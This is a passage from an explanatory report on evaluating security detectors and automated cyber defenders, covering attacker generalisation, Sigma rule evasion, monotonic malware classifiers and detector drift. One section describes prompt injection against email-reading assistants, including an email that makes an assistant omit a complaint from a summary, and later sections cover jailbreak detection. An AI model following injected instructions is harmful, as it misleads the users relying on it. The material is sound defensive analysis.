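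These percentages are easy to misread. For a negative score, the calculation is:

worsening = (old score − new score) / size of old score

For KEEP, this is 1,881.34 / 202.34, or 930%. The new loss is the old loss plus 930% of it, or 10.3 times the old loss. Likewise, an average worsening of 628% across the four defenders means that their losses grew to an average of 7.3 times their original size.

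The same extra loss is a larger percentage increase for a defender that started with a smaller loss. The second version of H-MARL lost 1,301 extra points, an increase of 138%, while H-MARL Expert lost only 717 extra points, an increase of 541%. The combined loss of all four defenders increased by 376%.

The percentage change also depends on where the scale puts zero. If CAGE 4 gave every defender one point per step for taking part, all scores would rise by 500. KEEP would then go from 297.66 to −1,583.68, a worsening of 632% instead of 930%, even though the events on the network were the same. The CyberWheel percentage has the same weakness, and it can exceed 100% if the score falls below zero. Readers should therefore look at the original scores, along with the score for doing nothing against the same attacker.

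Training an attacker doesn't guarantee a demanding test. Masukawa and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement-learning attackers, which worsened the CAGE 4 scores by only 36% on average. But in CyberWheel, the ordinary attacker lowered the defender's score to −66.35, which was worse than its score against the attacker generated by language models. A team that used only one kind of trained attacker could have underestimated the possible damage in one of the two simulations.

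### Pitfalls in reinforcement learning for security

Testing against a fixed attacker is a common weakness in this field. *SoK*, a 2026 review by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (not the industrial intrusion detection review with the same short title), examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8, including partial cases.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present | Partly present |
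|---|---|---|---|
| Policy convergence | The paper doesn't show that learning had settled before training stopped | 42% | 29% |
| Hyperparameter reporting | The paper leaves out training settings | 32% | 36% |
| Variance analysis | Researchers don't compare repeated training runs | 58% | 9% |
| Partial observability | The method treats incomplete information as complete | 30% | 30% |
| Problem specification | The states, actions, rewards or rules of the simulation are unclear | 6% | 53% |
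| Non-stationarity | Training doesn't allow for changing attackers or networks | 35% | 20% |
| Gain attribution | The simulation's design may explain the gains better than learning does | 23% | 27% |
| Application motivation | Researchers don't justify using reinforcement learning over other methods | 12% | 32% |
| Environment complexity | The simulation is too simple | 18% | 23% |
| Modelling correctness | The simulation misrepresents the security problem | 26% | 9% |
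| Underlying assumptions | The method needs conditions that real systems can't provide | 15% | 14% |

The most common non-stationarity fault was ignoring changes in how others behave, for instance by assuming a fixed attacker. Two reviewers judged each paper and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. Only seven of the papers are about automated network defence. The review also excluded teams of learning agents, so it doesn't cover the kind of defender that competes in CAGE 4.

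McFadden and colleagues also ran an experiment in MiniCAGE, a simulation of 13 machines based on an earlier CAGE competition. One of its two scripted attackers goes straight for a critical server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender trained on | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the wide-ranging attacker |
|---|---|---|
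| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Wide-ranging attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The defender trained on the direct attacker lost 85 more points against the wide-ranging attacker than against the direct one. About half of that difference arose because the wide-ranging attacker is harder to defend against, since even a defender trained on it lost 61.0 points. The remaining 43 points arose because the first defender had not trained on the wide-ranging attacker.

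In the second row, the defender trained on the wide-ranging attacker scored only 18 points lower when it faced the direct one, but a defender trained on the direct attacker scored 60 points higher than it did. Comparing a defender only with its own score against the attacker it trained on can therefore hide most of a weakness, because an easier attacker partly makes up for the defender's lack of preparation.

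Training on both attackers produced a more balanced defender, but its worst score was no better than that of the defender trained only on the wide-ranging attacker. Because this defender had trained on both attackers, the experiment can't show how it would handle a third.

### Weaknesses that the training score hides

Researchers usually judge a defender by the reward they trained it with. Bates and colleagues instead counted the machines the attacker controlled, including any it took and lost within one step. Suppose an attacker that holds two machines takes a third, and the defender restores it before the step ends. Bates and colleagues would count three compromised machines, rather than the two in the usual score.

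They used this measure to compare rewards in MiniCAGE. The standard reward combines penalties for several kinds of damage and for some of the defender's actions. A simpler reward gives a point for each step in which the attacker controls no machine and hasn't left the part of the network with ordinary users' computers. They trained 25 defenders with each reward.

| Average result | Standard reward | Simple reward |
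|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised machines per step, worst 5% of cases | 2.02 | 3.11 |
| Disruptions of the critical server per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Full takeovers in the critical server's part of the network, per episode | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Full takeovers in the middle part of the network, per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |

Bates and colleagues prefer the simple reward because defenders trained with it kept attackers mostly on users' computers, which have the fewest privileges. They also conclude that such rewards lower the risk of very bad outcomes. That was true in their other simulation, Yawning Titan, but not in MiniCAGE, judging by the worst 5% of cases. A company that cares most about its critical server might prefer the standard reward, since that server was disrupted about nine times as often with the simple one. Neither training score would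 have revealed these differences.

Most simulations have the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, which can also hide a weakness. In a Yawning Titan network of 50 machines, defenders trained with the best reward allowed an average of 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first. When the order was random, the average was 18.04, even though the defenders had trained under random order too. The best of the 25 defenders still allowed only 0.94, so a team that trained just one could have had a very good or very poor result.

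### A test protocol

An evaluator can combine these lessons as follows:

1. Build several attackers that differ in both goal and method. Changing only the speed of one script isn't enough.
2. Keep some attackers out of training, including at least one with an unfamiliar goal and one with an unfamiliar method. Don't use them to choose settings or decide when to stop training.
3. Train the defender at least five times, the minimum that McFadden and colleagues recommend, and preferably 20 or more. Fix all random seeds, including those for the defender's own choices.
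4. For every attacker, also measure the loss of a defender that does nothing and of a specialist trained on that attacker.
5. Randomise the order of moves.
6. Report the results for each attacker, the worst attacker, and the worst 5% of episodes. Include damage measures that don't depend on the reward.
7. At every step, record the true state of the network, what the defender ordered, what it actually did and the reward.

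Test reports should include even settings that seem minor. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −552.22 when Rice and colleagues made it always take its top-ranked action instead of drawing one at random.

Suppose the login company tests its alarm-response program this way, with these average losses:

| Attacker | In training? | Loss if the defender does nothing | Specialist's loss | Tested defender's loss | Share of avoidable loss prevented |
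|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft, ordinary login | Yes | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Disruption, ordinary login | Yes | 200 | 20 | 24 | 98% |
| Data theft, old gateway | No | 120 | 20 | 90 | 30% |
| Disruption, old gateway | No | 300 | 90 | 110 | 90% |

The last column divides the loss that the tested defender prevented by the loss that the specialist prevented. For data theft through the gateway, it is (120 − 90) / (120 − 20), or 30%. Disruption through the gateway causes the largest loss, but most of it would occur even with a specialist. Better training would help most against data theft through the gateway. The company needs both figures, because it also has to know the largest loss to decide how much damage to prepare for.

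To help explain a poor result, engineers can use the log to count how often training reached each state, as in the inventory of login states, with the attacker's current position as an extra factor. Suppose the attacker controlled an administrator's account in 4,000 of the first 10,000 training episodes but in only three of the last 10,000. The finished defender stops most attacks early and may have lost what it had learned about later stages. Engineers can start some training and test episodes with that account already under the attacker's control. CAGE 4's evaluation program doesn't record the true state or the reward at each step, so engineers would have to add that logging.

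### How far simulated results can be trusted

Simulations leave out much of what happens on a real network. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers don't take turns and may do things that no script includes. Simplification can also inflate results. McFadden and colleagues trained a program to find security flaws in web applications. It found 88.5% of the flaws when the applications didn't filter their input, but only 41.1% when they did.

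These limits weaken good results more than bad ones. If a defender fails after a modest change to an attacker in the same simulation, there is little reason to expect it to cope with the larger differences on a real network. But a sixfold loss in CAGE 4 doesn't mean a sixfold loss for a company, and the restore penalty shows that a simulator fault alone can change a score. Engineers should confirm from the log that the attacker did more damage, then repeat the most serious failures on an isolated test network with real machines.

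The other objection is that an attacker trained against a known defender is stronger than most real ones. Masukawa and colleagues' attackers could practise repeatedly against the exact defender they would face, which few intruders can do on a company's network, so their results are a poor estimate of ordinary losses. But H-MARL Expert scored almost the same against Rice and colleagues' altered attacker, which had no such training (−842.76), as against the trained attacker (−849.85). Attackers can also practise on KEEP and H-MARL Expert in private, as they can on openly released detectors.

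The damage done by an attacker trained against the defender is also not an upper limit, since a better attacker may exist. To estimate everyday losses, the company should use attackers that are independent of its defender and weight each type by how common it is in the company's incident records. It should separately report the results of attackers trained against the defender as the worst damage found so far.

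## Choosing what to leave to rules and what to learned detection

Even thorough testing can only tell a company how often a learned detector or defender succeeds. For some attacks, no achievable success rate is good enough, and the company has to decide which of those attacks a written rule could prevent outright.

### What each approach guarantees

A rule produces the same result for every match, and anyone can find its gaps by reading it. The login company's second-factor rule could block any session on the old gateway that lacks a second factor, instead of only raising an alarm.

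A learned detector can catch attacks that nobody has described, because new variants often resemble old ones. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that static methods written by people can't keep up with changing networks and threats, so machine learning is unavoidable in security. Microsoft reported that the models in its own product were at least 20% more precise than hand-written heuristics. It said the models used thousands of signals, while an analyst can weigh only a few when writing a rule. The 20% figure comes from the vendor, and precision doesn't measure how many attacks either approach missed.

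The price of generalising is that nobody can know the verdict on a particular new case without running the detector. That doesn't make the verdict random. A recall of 99% describes a large collection of attacks, and a fixed model usually gives the same input the same score every time. (There are exceptions, such as the network defender KEEP, which draws its actions at random.)

A learned detector's verdict is hard to predict because a small change in the input can move the score across the threshold. Suppose the login detector's threshold is 0.5, and an eighth failed password on a new device at the weekend raises the score from 0.48 to 0.52. On a familiar device, the eighth failure might change nothing. A rule that allows 19 failed logins also has a sharp cutoff, but it is the same for everyone and an engineer can read it in the rule. An engineer can replay an attack that the learned detector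 missed and reproduce the miss, but a detector that catches one attack may still miss a nearly identical one.

### How attackers get around rules

Many companies collect their security logs in one system and search them with rules. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 such rules from Sigma, a widely used public collection. These rules look for malicious program launches on Windows, mostly by searching the command line, the text that starts a program and sets its options.

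For each rule, the researchers tried to run a command that matched it. They then looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without setting off that rule or any new one. They fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded 19, or 44% in total. They suspected that another 51 were evadable but couldn't confirm it. Five kinds of change were enough:

| Change | Text the rule looks for | Text that evades it |
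|---|---|---|
| Insert ignored characters | `/create` | `/"create"` |
| Substitute a synonym | `-O` | `--remote-name` |
| Omit something optional | `cscript.exe` | `cscript` |
| Reorder the options | `-ma ls` | `ls -ma` |
| Write a value differently | `127.0.0.1` | `2130706433` |

Attackers can read public rules as easily as defenders can, and can practise against them in private. A readable rule can also be wrong. Twelve of the 292 rules failed to detect what they were written to detect. A company should therefore test every rule with at least one attack that ought to match, and then with several rewordings of that attack.

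Sigma's rules are easy to evade because they describe text the attacker writes. The second-factor rule is much harder to evade because the gateway checks the factor before it opens a session, however the request is worded. When engineers have a choice, they should write rules about the actions the system carries out.

### Rules that respond to faulty alerts

A rule can also fail because its input is wrong. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) compared automated defenders on a simulated network. One followed a script that defended a machine as soon as an alert concerned it, for example by shutting it down. Two others learned by reinforcement learning, one with perfect alerts and one with faulty ones. Defenders lost points for what the attacker reached and for machines they took out of service themselves.

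| Defender | Average score, perfect alerts | Average score, faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Trained with faulty alerts | −9,614 | −60,355 |
| Does nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 |

At every time step, each attack step the attacker hadn't taken had a 1% chance of appearing as an alert, and each one taken had a 1% chance of staying hidden. Even these low error rates produced many false alerts. The training networks had about 260 observable attack steps on average, so there were about three false alerts at a time. The test ran for at least 500 time steps on a larger network, so an episode could easily have had more than a thousand.

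The scripted defender's loss grew tenfold, while the standard deviation between episodes fell from 5,291 to 914. This small variation suggests that the loss depended little on what the attacker did, and that most of it probably came from machines the defender had shut down. Learning barely helped, since the defender trained with faulty alerts did best by only 2% when alerts were faulty, and did worst when they were perfect. Faulty alerts are also more realistic, since Nyberg and colleagues estimate a false-positive rate of 1.7% per attack step on the network they modelled, even with no users on it. They ran these tests only in simulation, against three scripted attackers.

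If the login company locked every account that its original detector flagged, it would lock out the users of about 1,000 legitimate sessions a day. Asking for a second factor instead would delay each of them by a few seconds. The company should therefore respond automatically to a learned detector's alarms only in ways that it can tolerate getting wrong 1,000 times a day.

### A decision procedure

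For each kind of attack, the company can work through these steps:

1. Write the forbidden action as a condition that the system can check for itself. If the condition needs a word like "suspicious", it isn't exact.
2. Count how many legitimate events in last month's logs the condition would have blocked.
3. If the condition is exact, one miss is intolerable and the company can bear the cost to legitimate users, enforce the rule in the system that performs the action.
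4. If the category is open-ended, use a learned detector and set error rates for each state.
5. If the rule covers only part of the danger, or the detector misses too much, use both.
6. If both together still leave too much risk, remove the function or limit the damage an attacker can do with it.

For the login company, the result might look like this:

| State | Forbidden action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
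| Old gateway | Any session, or any session without a hardware key | Enforced rule |
| Administrator accounts | Login from a device that the company doesn't manage | Enforced rule and learned detector |
| Ordinary logins | Session opened by someone other than the account's owner | Learned detector |

The company can't state the last of these as an exact condition, because a thief who has the password and imitates the owner's device may send the same data as the owner.

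Closing the gateway would force 199 legitimate sessions a day onto another route, but the company would no longer have to worry about the detector's recall at the gateway. It would also avoid the ten false alarms a day that the specification allowed there and the 59 or more staged attacks needed to confirm 95% recall. If some employees can't work without the gateway, requiring a second factor is the next best choice. A hardware key is safer than a code sent by text message, since some attackers hijack phone numbers.

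Once the rule stops attackers from using the gateway, they may try the ordinary login page. If the one gateway attack a day moves there and the detector catches only the required 90% of attacks, the company will miss one about every ten days instead of every day.

### What a second layer adds

When a company uses a rule and a detector together, an attack gets through only if both miss it:

share missed by both = share the rule misses × share of those that the detector also misses

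Suppose the rule misses 10% of attacks and the detector misses 1%. If their misses are independent, the detector misses 1% of the attacks that the rule misses, so together they miss 0.1% of all attacks. If the rule also misses every attack that the detector misses, together they miss 1%, and the rule adds nothing. If they never miss the same attack, together they catch every attack.

Separate tests of the two layers can't distinguish these cases. The company has to run both on the same attacks and count the overlap. Suppose it does this with 2,000 attacks:

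| | Rule catches | Rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector catches | 1,792 | 188 |
| Detector misses | 8 | 12 |

The two layers miss 12 attacks together, or 0.6%. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about two together. With so few joint misses, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 1%, so the company should collect more attacks that the rule misses and run the detector on those. It should also count joint misses separately for each state, because an attacker can look for a state where both layers are weak.

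Layers also add false alarms. If the rule flags 0.05% of benign sessions and the detector 0.1%, raising an alarm when either fires could produce up to 1,500 false alarms a day. Requiring both to fire would cut that number but miss 10.4% of the attacks in the table (208 of 2,000).

Uetz and colleagues measured something close to this overlap. They built AMIDES, a detector that runs beside the Sigma rules. It learns from the text that the rules search for and from the company's own harmless commands, so it doesn't require collecting examples of attacks. They tested it on 512 commands they wrote to evade the rules. The rules missed all of these by design, and AMIDES caught 70% with no false alarms, so the two layers together missed 30% of the attacks tailored to the rules.

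The absence of false alarms may not carry over to other companies. The harmless data came from a network with more than 50,000 users and included 155 million program launches, but the machines ran a remote-controlled browser and a few related applications, and the launches involved only 266 different program names. The researchers wrote their commands to evade the rules and not AMIDES, so an attacker who knew about both layers might evade detection more often.

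Two learned detectors may share more weaknesses than a rule and a learned detector do. Hoffman warns that models trained in different ways can still learn the same spurious correlations, and that an input that fools one model often fools others built for the same task. Layers that use different information are more promising. To detect malware, a company could use both a model that reads the file and a sandbox, an isolated computer where defenders run the file and watch what it does. According to Hoffman, such layering is why vendors who use machine learning in a limited role generally don't see attacks on their models as a serious threat.

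### Classifiers that ignore added benign content

Some learned detectors offer one guarantee that resembles a rule's. Attackers often hide malware by adding harmless content to it, such as code from a popular app. A monotonic classifier is one whose score never falls when a feature increases. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives the definition for a classifier *f* and two files with features *x* and *x*′:

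if *x* ≤ *x*′, then *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

Here *x* ≤ *x*′ means that every feature of the second file is at least as large as the same feature of the first.

Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points if an app can send text messages, adds 2 if it hides its icon, and subtracts 1 for each well-known advertising library. It flags apps that score 4 or more. A malicious app with the first two features scores 5, but its author can add two advertising libraries to lower the score to 3. In a monotonic version, no feature may subtract points, so the app still scores 5 however many libraries its author adds. An engineer can know before seeing an app that adding libraries won't lower its score, but not whether the detector would flag the original app.

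As Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) explain in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, the guarantee holds only if attackers can raise the features but not lower them. Attackers can't easily lower a count of imported functions without the malware's source code, but they can easily lower the share of a file's bytes that have a certain value by adding bytes with other values. The EMBER features include such shares, and with those features a monotonic neural network withstood attacks on only 71.5% of the malware files tested, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

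A monotonic detector would probably help little with logins, because attackers can remove many suspicious signals by waiting for office hours or changing the browser's settings.

Microsoft began using monotonic models in its Defender antivirus in late 2018, soon after Incer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed them for detecting malware. By July 2019, it had three. One advantage was that they ignored digital signatures, which the makers of the LockerGoga ransomware had obtained from a trusted authority to make their files look legitimate. Microsoft acknowledged that the monotonic models detected less malware overall, so it ran them alongside its ordinary ones.

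Microsoft reported that one of the three blocked malware that nothing else blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is the right kind of figure for judging an extra layer because it counts only what the layer adds. But Microsoft didn't give the total number of attacks or the number of false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate a miss rate from it.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

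In his December 2021 brief for CSET, Hoffman treated monotonic classifiers as one case of a wider problem. He argued that accuracy and resistance to deception may be fundamentally in conflict, because the patterns that attackers exploit are often useful for ordinary predictions. A car maker could accept the less robust of two systems if nobody is likely to attack it, but a security team uses its detector against attackers, so it has to choose between kinds of attack. For example, hardening a model against disguised malware traffic may make it worse at recognising malware traffic that isn't disguised.

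The choice between an ordinary detector and a hardened one depends on how many attacks are disguised. Suppose the ordinary detector catches 99% of undisguised attacks and 5% of disguised ones, while the hardened one catches 90% of both. If *d* is the share of attacks that are disguised, the ordinary detector's recall is 0.99 − 0.94*d*, which falls below the hardened detector's 90% once *d* exceeds about 10%.

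Early evidence supported the brief. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports that the monotonic property lowered the detection rate of Incer and colleagues' classifier by 13%. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the property's effect on Android malware detection. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on 30 months of later apps.

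| Type of model | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| MalSets, a new design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

MalSets converts each feature of an app into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps the highest number any feature produced, then adds up these maximums using weights that can't be negative. Adding a feature can't lower any of the maximums, so it can't lower the score, which makes MalSets monotonic. MalSets also takes every feature as text, whereas the other detectors use only 10,000 features chosen in advance. This matters because a monotonic detector must score a benign app at least as high as any malware whose features are all in the app. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of the malware when the detector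 used the fixed list of features, but only 3% when it used every feature.

They then let attackers insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps into each malicious one. An attacker who knew the model evaded nearly all the ordinary detectors at least 95% of the time and never evaded a monotonic one. When attackers disguised all the malware, including the samples used in the monthly updates, the ordinary version of MalSets fell from an F1 of 48.1% to between 30.3% and 36.7%, depending on how persistent the attackers were. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4%, nearly ten points below the ordinary version without attacks and about two to eight points above it with them.

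"Never evaded" applies only to malware that the detector had flagged before the attacker changed it. The detector's F1 of 38.4% means that it made many mistakes even without evasion attempts. The experiment also used a single dataset and excluded attacks that remove or disguise malicious features.

Teams that don't need guaranteed resistance to attacks have less demanding options. Gimenez and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled examples of disguised malware to the training data. About 95% of attacks then failed, and the AUC of their tree-based models did not fall. This seems to contradict Hoffman, but recall at low false-positive rates could have dropped without lowering the AUC. The method also requires examples of the attacks in advance.

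The same study shows why a proof gives more assurance than a perfect test score. The researchers picked 40 features that attackers would struggle to lower, and used them in a monotonic network and an ordinary one. Both networks withstood every attack on 200 malware files, and the ordinary one had the higher AUC, at 89.9% against 69.0%. But 200 successes only rule out an evasion rate above about 1.5% for the eight attack methods tested, and a ninth might beat the ordinary network every time. The monotonic network will withstand any method that can't lower a feature. Most teams would still be wise to choose the ordinary network as their main detector, because an AUC of 69.0% is too low to be useful alone, and to add a monotonic one if it catches attacks that the other misses.

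### Enforced limits against malicious prompts

Prompt injections can take an open-ended range of forms, but the actions a system must prevent are often limited. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the main defence should restrict those actions.

SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no such separation. Developers can mark which parts are data, which makes attacks harder, but the model may still follow an instruction in the data. David C therefore thinks prompt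 injection may never have a complete fix, and is wary of filters that block known phrases because attackers can reword them endlessly. Released detectors have had uneven results, which supports this caution.

The alternative is to enforce limits in ordinary software outside the model. One simple way is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company can't issue refunds, so an assistant reading the stranger's email can't either, whatever the email says. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

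These limits make the assistant less useful, but David C doesn't measure how much. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 outside emails a day, and 150 contain a legitimate request for a refund or a changed booking. If the assistant can only draft each action and an employee needs 30 seconds to approve it, the approvals take 75 minutes a day. That is a small burden if a fraudulent refund costs thousands of dollars, but a large one if the company bought the assistant so that nobody would have to read those emails. The employee will also sometimes approve a bad request.

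Limits on actions don't help when the attacker wants to change only what the assistant tells its user. An email could make the assistant leave a complaint out of a summary without triggering any forbidden action. Detectors can also do badly on these attacks, as Liu's language-model judge did. A company could still keep a detector for them and log the assistant's failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, as David C points out. Someone should still read the original email when a decision depends on the summary being complete.

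## Retesting as attacks, networks and models change

A test measures how well a detector performs at the time of the test. Drift is change over time in attacks or benign activity that makes the training data unrepresentative. It can lower recall or raise the false-positive rate even if nobody changes the detector.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a prompt detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The timing of the jailbreaks is partly simulated, because the team drew some of them from archived copies of a website in proportion to users' votes.

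### What causes drift

New attacks are the most obvious reason to retest. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) reviews work that distinguishes new malware families from changed versions of old ones, such as newly packed files. Malware also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a bug fix or a newer compiler.

Some attacks change in response to detectors. *Trident: Improving Malware Detection with LLMs and Behavioral Features* (2026, unrelated to the TRIDENT study of network attackers) cites a finding that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanners such as VirusTotal, then modify the code until no scanner flags it.

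Benign activity changes too. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) note in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that updates to legitimate apps usually have little effect on malware detectors. Benign changes probably affect a login detector more, because one change to the login page can alter every session.

Drift can also make a rare state common. Suppose the login company trained its detector when nearly all attacks imitated office computers, and a year later most imitate phones:

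| Device type | Share of attacks in training | Share a year later | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 98% | 40% | 95% |
| Phone | 2% | 60% | 70% |

Overall recall falls from 94.5% to 80%, although recall on each device type is the same as before. If attacks from office computers later fall to 1% of the total and the company's engineers retrain only on recent data, the new detector will have few examples of these attacks to learn from and may miss them. Attackers can then go back to the old method.

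### Testing on later data

A random split hides drift because it puts examples from every month into both training and test data. A dated test keeps them in order:

1. Choose a cutoff date, and train only on sessions from before it, using only labels that the company had by then.
2. Choose the threshold on sessions from before the cutoff that the detector didn't train on.
3. Test on each later month separately, taking attacks and benign sessions from the same month.
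4. Use a realistic share of attacks to calculate precision.
5. Plot recall and the false-positive rate by month.
6. Repeat with several other cutoff dates.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, turned earlier ideas about dated tests into a standard method. They set three constraints:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Malicious and benign examples in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can separate them by age, for instance by recognising functions that only newer versions of Android offer.
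- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps.

They also introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which summarises a score *f* over *N* test periods:

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2

Suppose the login detector's recall is 98%, 97%, 92% and 80% in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 97.5%, 94.5% and 86%, and the AUT is the mean of these, 92.7%. This is above the 90% that the company requires for ordinary logins, even though recall fell below 90% in the last month. AUT is useful for comparing detectors, but the company needs the monthly figures to decide when to retrain.

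Pendlebury and colleagues tested Drebin and MamaDroid, two of the Android detectors that Tegegn and Rubin later compared with package names, on 129,728 apps. For the dated test, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next 24 months:

| Detector | F1, cross-validation | F1, dated test | Precision, dated test | Recall, dated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
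| MamaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The dated figures are AUTs (area under time). Precision stayed fairly high while recall was poor, much as Kus and colleagues found with industrial detectors. The MamaDroid paper had reported an F1 of up to 0.99, but on a dataset that was 86% malware.

The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between the two tests, since cross-validation drew on all three years. The chronological order of the training and test data also seems to matter. When Pendlebury and colleagues tested Drebin on apps older than its training data, its F1 was 0.76.

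### Flaws that remain in dated datasets

Following the three constraints doesn't guarantee a reliable result. In January 2026, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets that both met them, APIGraph and Transcendent. Five detectors all scored higher on APIGraph, even over the same years. The researchers looked for causes and found five:

| Choice in building the dataset | Comparison | Result |
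|---|---|---|
| Type of date | Same years, sampled from the app collection as it stood in 2019 and in 2025 | The 2025 samples had more malware from familiar families in the last two years |
| One split by date | Drebin trained on each of four years and tested on the next | AUT from 0.63 to 0.80 |
| App stores | Drebin trained on Google Play apps, then tested on Google Play and on other stores | F1 of 0.78 and 0.27 |
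| Label threshold | The detector HCC on malware flagged by at least 15 antivirus products, and by at least two | AUT of 0.84 and 0.77 |
| Size and sampling | Drebin on a plain random sample, and on a larger one with 10% malware | AUT of 0.09 and 0.43 |

The comparisons use different data, so their effects can't be added together. The plain random sample contained only 206 malicious apps, which explains much of its very low score. The label threshold made no statistically significant difference on Transcendent as a whole.

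App stores had the largest effect. When benign and malicious apps came from different stores, Drebin's F1 was 0.90, but swapping the stores in the test data reduced it to 0.08. This supports Arp and colleagues' finding that a detector can learn to recognise the store.

Dates are harder to establish. Pendlebury and colleagues dated apps by when their code was last modified, which they considered reliable after checking it against VirusTotal records for 25,000 apps. Chow and colleagues point out that attackers can change this date and that old malware returns. Industry partners confirmed that such malware still circulates years after it first appeared. VirusTotal's dates matched the Google Play upload dates poorly, and for malware in 2023 no better than random dates. Chow and colleagues recommend using the upload date to represent what a store's users face.

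A single split can also favour the wrong detector. On Transcendent, MalScan beat Drebin in the last of the four yearly tests, with an AUT of 0.83 against 0.80, but lost the other three by 0.10 to 0.33. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several splits. Over these four tests, the mean was 0.72 for Drebin and 0.56 for MalScan, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.16.

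They also reviewed 42 datasets used in 154 papers and found that 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations. Some of the recommendations are their own proposals, so a violation doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong.

### How much retraining helps

Retraining on recent data is the usual response to drift. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month with different numbers of newly labelled apps, choosing those about which the detector was least certain:

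| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled over 24 months | AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 |

Labeling the first 1% of apps produced more than half of the possible gain. By one estimate, an average company could label 80 files a day. At that rate, labeling this 1% (709 apps) would take about nine days, while labeling all 71,988 would take nearly two and a half years. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), cautions that performance may vary over time even with retraining.

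Piet and colleagues retrained the prompt detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels instead of new human ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% and worked as well as having people label everything. Jailbreaks in the data changed slowly enough for each version to detect most of the next week's attacks. The method fails on completely new attacks, because a detector that misclassifies one as benign will then train on that mistake. The team also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

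### When an update loses old detections

A retrained detector can have higher overall recall and still miss attacks that the old one caught. Ghiani and colleagues call this a security regression, and each such attack a negative flip. For a set of test attacks:

regression rate = attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses / all attacks tested

Suppose the login company has kept the old gateway open and runs both versions of its detector on 1,000 staged attacks:

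| State | Attacks | Old version catches | Lost | Gained | New version catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logins | 640 | 600 | 2 | 24 | 622 |
| Administrator accounts | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Old gateway | 60 | 60 | 18 | 0 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 20 | 24 | 964 |

Overall recall rises from 96.0% to 96.4%, but the regression rate is 2%, and recall at the gateway falls from 100% to 70%. The company should reject the new version or keep the old one for gateway sessions only. Keeping the old version for those sessions would add at most ten false alarms a day if it meets the specification.

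Ghiani and colleagues measured regressions on Android malware from 2017 to 2019, updating a small neural network every three months. When they trained it on new data only, an average of 3.17% of malicious apps became negative flips at each update, meaning that the old model detected them and the new one missed them. The rate was about 6% for linear models and 7.08% for a larger neural network. Training the small network on all old and new data reduced its rate to 1.16%. A company with a modest dataset can retrain on everything, but antivirus vendors receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day.

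The researchers reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss when the new version's output moved away from the old one's, with extra weight on apps that the old version had classified correctly. On the 2017–2019 data, this cut the regression rate from 3.17% to 1.05%, while recall fell only from 84.0% to 83.7%. On a second dataset, the regression rate fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but recall dropped from 84.9% to 81.3%. A team that minimised only regressions could therefore make its detector miss more attacks.

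### Monitoring after release

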